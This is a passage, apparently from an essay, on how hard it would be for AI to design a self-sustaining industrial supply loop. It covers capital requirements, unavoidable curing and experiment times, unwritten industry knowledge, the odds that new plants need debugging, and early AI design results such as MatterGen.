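| 9 times | 7.8 years | Never doubles |

How much simpler methods slow growth depends heavily on which industries the designer simplifies. If construction and machinery account for half of the loop's capital and simpler methods triple the capital they need, the total doubles and growth halves. But if chip plants and their suppliers account for only 2%, even a tenfold increase in the capital they need would raise the total by 18% and reduce growth only from 0.8 to 0.68.

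The best industries to simplify are those with long supply chains and little capital. Electron-beam lithography is a good candidate for simplifying chipmaking. It draws a chip's pattern with a beam of electrons instead of printing it all at once, and the machines are much easier to build than ASML's. They are also extremely slow, so chipmakers mostly use them to make the masks for other machines. If closing the loop mattered more than cost, warehouses full of them could make up for their slowness. The loop would still need very pure silicon, vacuum pumps, and etching and coating equipment, so this would remove the hardest machine to build from the chip industry but leave most of the others.

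Slow growth is acceptable if the alternative is no growth, as it might be on the Moon, in a country that had lost its trade, or for an AI system that only had to keep itself running without people. In an arms race, slow growth would be a serious handicap. Suppose a simple loop grows at 0.27 a year, and a complicated loop that starts at the same size five years later grows at 0.8. The complicated loop overtakes the simple one two and a half years after starting. A simple loop is therefore most useful as a starting point, and its owners could add specialized plants as it grew.

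### What takes time however good the designer is?

Some steps take a minimum time that better planning cannot shorten. Even with the fastest building times in Binder's model, concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure and new catalysts need conditioning. Precast concrete still takes two weeks to cure.

Experiments take time too. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in production, so ten rounds of changes, each based on the results of the last, take two and a half years. Binder assumes that AI could cut the production time to a third, which would reduce the ten rounds to about ten months. Running more trials side by side helps only when engineers don't need the result of one to choose the next. A thousand test rigs could show which of a thousand solar films survives a year outdoors, but the test would still take a year. Stronger light and heat can speed up ageing but may cause faults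 that would never occur in normal use.

Simulation can reduce the number of rounds by ruling out bad designs in advance. It works well when the physics is well understood, as with stress in a bracket or heat flow through a wall. It is less reliable when the outcome depends on trace impurities or surface wear. Even a process that looks wasteful can be hard to improve. According to Binder, titanium is still made by an energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace that process has failed.

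*Silicon Leash*, a blog post, makes the strongest claim about delay. ASML spent 17 years and more than €6 billion developing its extreme-ultraviolet machines, and the post argues that no algorithm could skip that timeline. This goes too far, because ASML had to find out whether the method would work at all, and a later builder would already know. But the later builder would still have to polish the mirrors to atomic flatness and measure how well they worked.

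Much of the knowledge involved is also unwritten. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind only the machines and textbooks, restarting the plants could well take decades, because thousands of people know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that chip researchers pass on specialized knowledge from master to apprentice, mostly outside AI companies, which makes it hard to collect as training data.

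Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could start out doing a task badly and learn by trial and error. The first answer is convincing for chip plants, where demand is enormous, but less so for obscure suppliers further up the chain, as interviewer Clara Collier suggests. It also does little for a redesigned industry, because nobody has experience running the new processes. The AI would have to rely on trial and error, which involves a lot of waiting.

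New plants then need debugging, and a closed loop needs all of them to work. Suppose a loop has 100 redesigned plants, each with a 90% chance of running properly after a year. About ten will be late, and the chance that none is late is roughly 1 in 38,000. A loop on Earth could import the missing products at first and grow while engineers fixed the remaining plants, but a loop without suppliers would have to wait until every plant worked.

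### What has AI designed so far?

AI has already produced some large savings on single products. *Toward deep automation* quotes a BBC report on a Chinese company that makes a chess-playing robot. The company found that the robot's arm would push the price up to about $40,000, but says the cost fell to $1,000 after it used AI to do some of the engineers' work. A cheaper arm isn't necessarily simpler to supply, though, because products are often cheap when their parts are mass-produced by many specialized factories.

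In materials science, Microsoft researchers published MatterGen in January 2025, an AI model that proposes crystals with requested properties. They requested a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals, made one of the proposed crystals in the laboratory, and measured 169, which is close for a first attempt. Automated laboratories can also make new materials. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, though other chemists later argued that none of them was new. AI has improved a great deal since then, but once a laboratory sample exists, someone still has to develop a process that makes the material by the ton from ingredients the loop can supply, and then show that the material lasts.

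AI can help sooner with running existing processes. Factory engineers often change a setting without recording whether the change improved anything. Today's AI systems can write software to collect and analyse data on these changes, and fix the faulty code that sometimes stops automated machining cells.

Binder's power system is a rare attempt to use AI to redesign a whole branch of industry. Claude helped design the components and estimated the size of the plants. The design is detailed enough for others to check, but nobody has built it, and it would supply only electricity. A closed loop would need similar work on chips, robots, vehicles, chemicals and machine tools, followed by years of testing.

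Very few people are doing this work. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but rarely about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. It recommends choosing one technology, defining it concretely and stating what the AI can do. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain behind today's AI systems, including how many people each step still needs. She guesses that the total is in the tens of millions of people.
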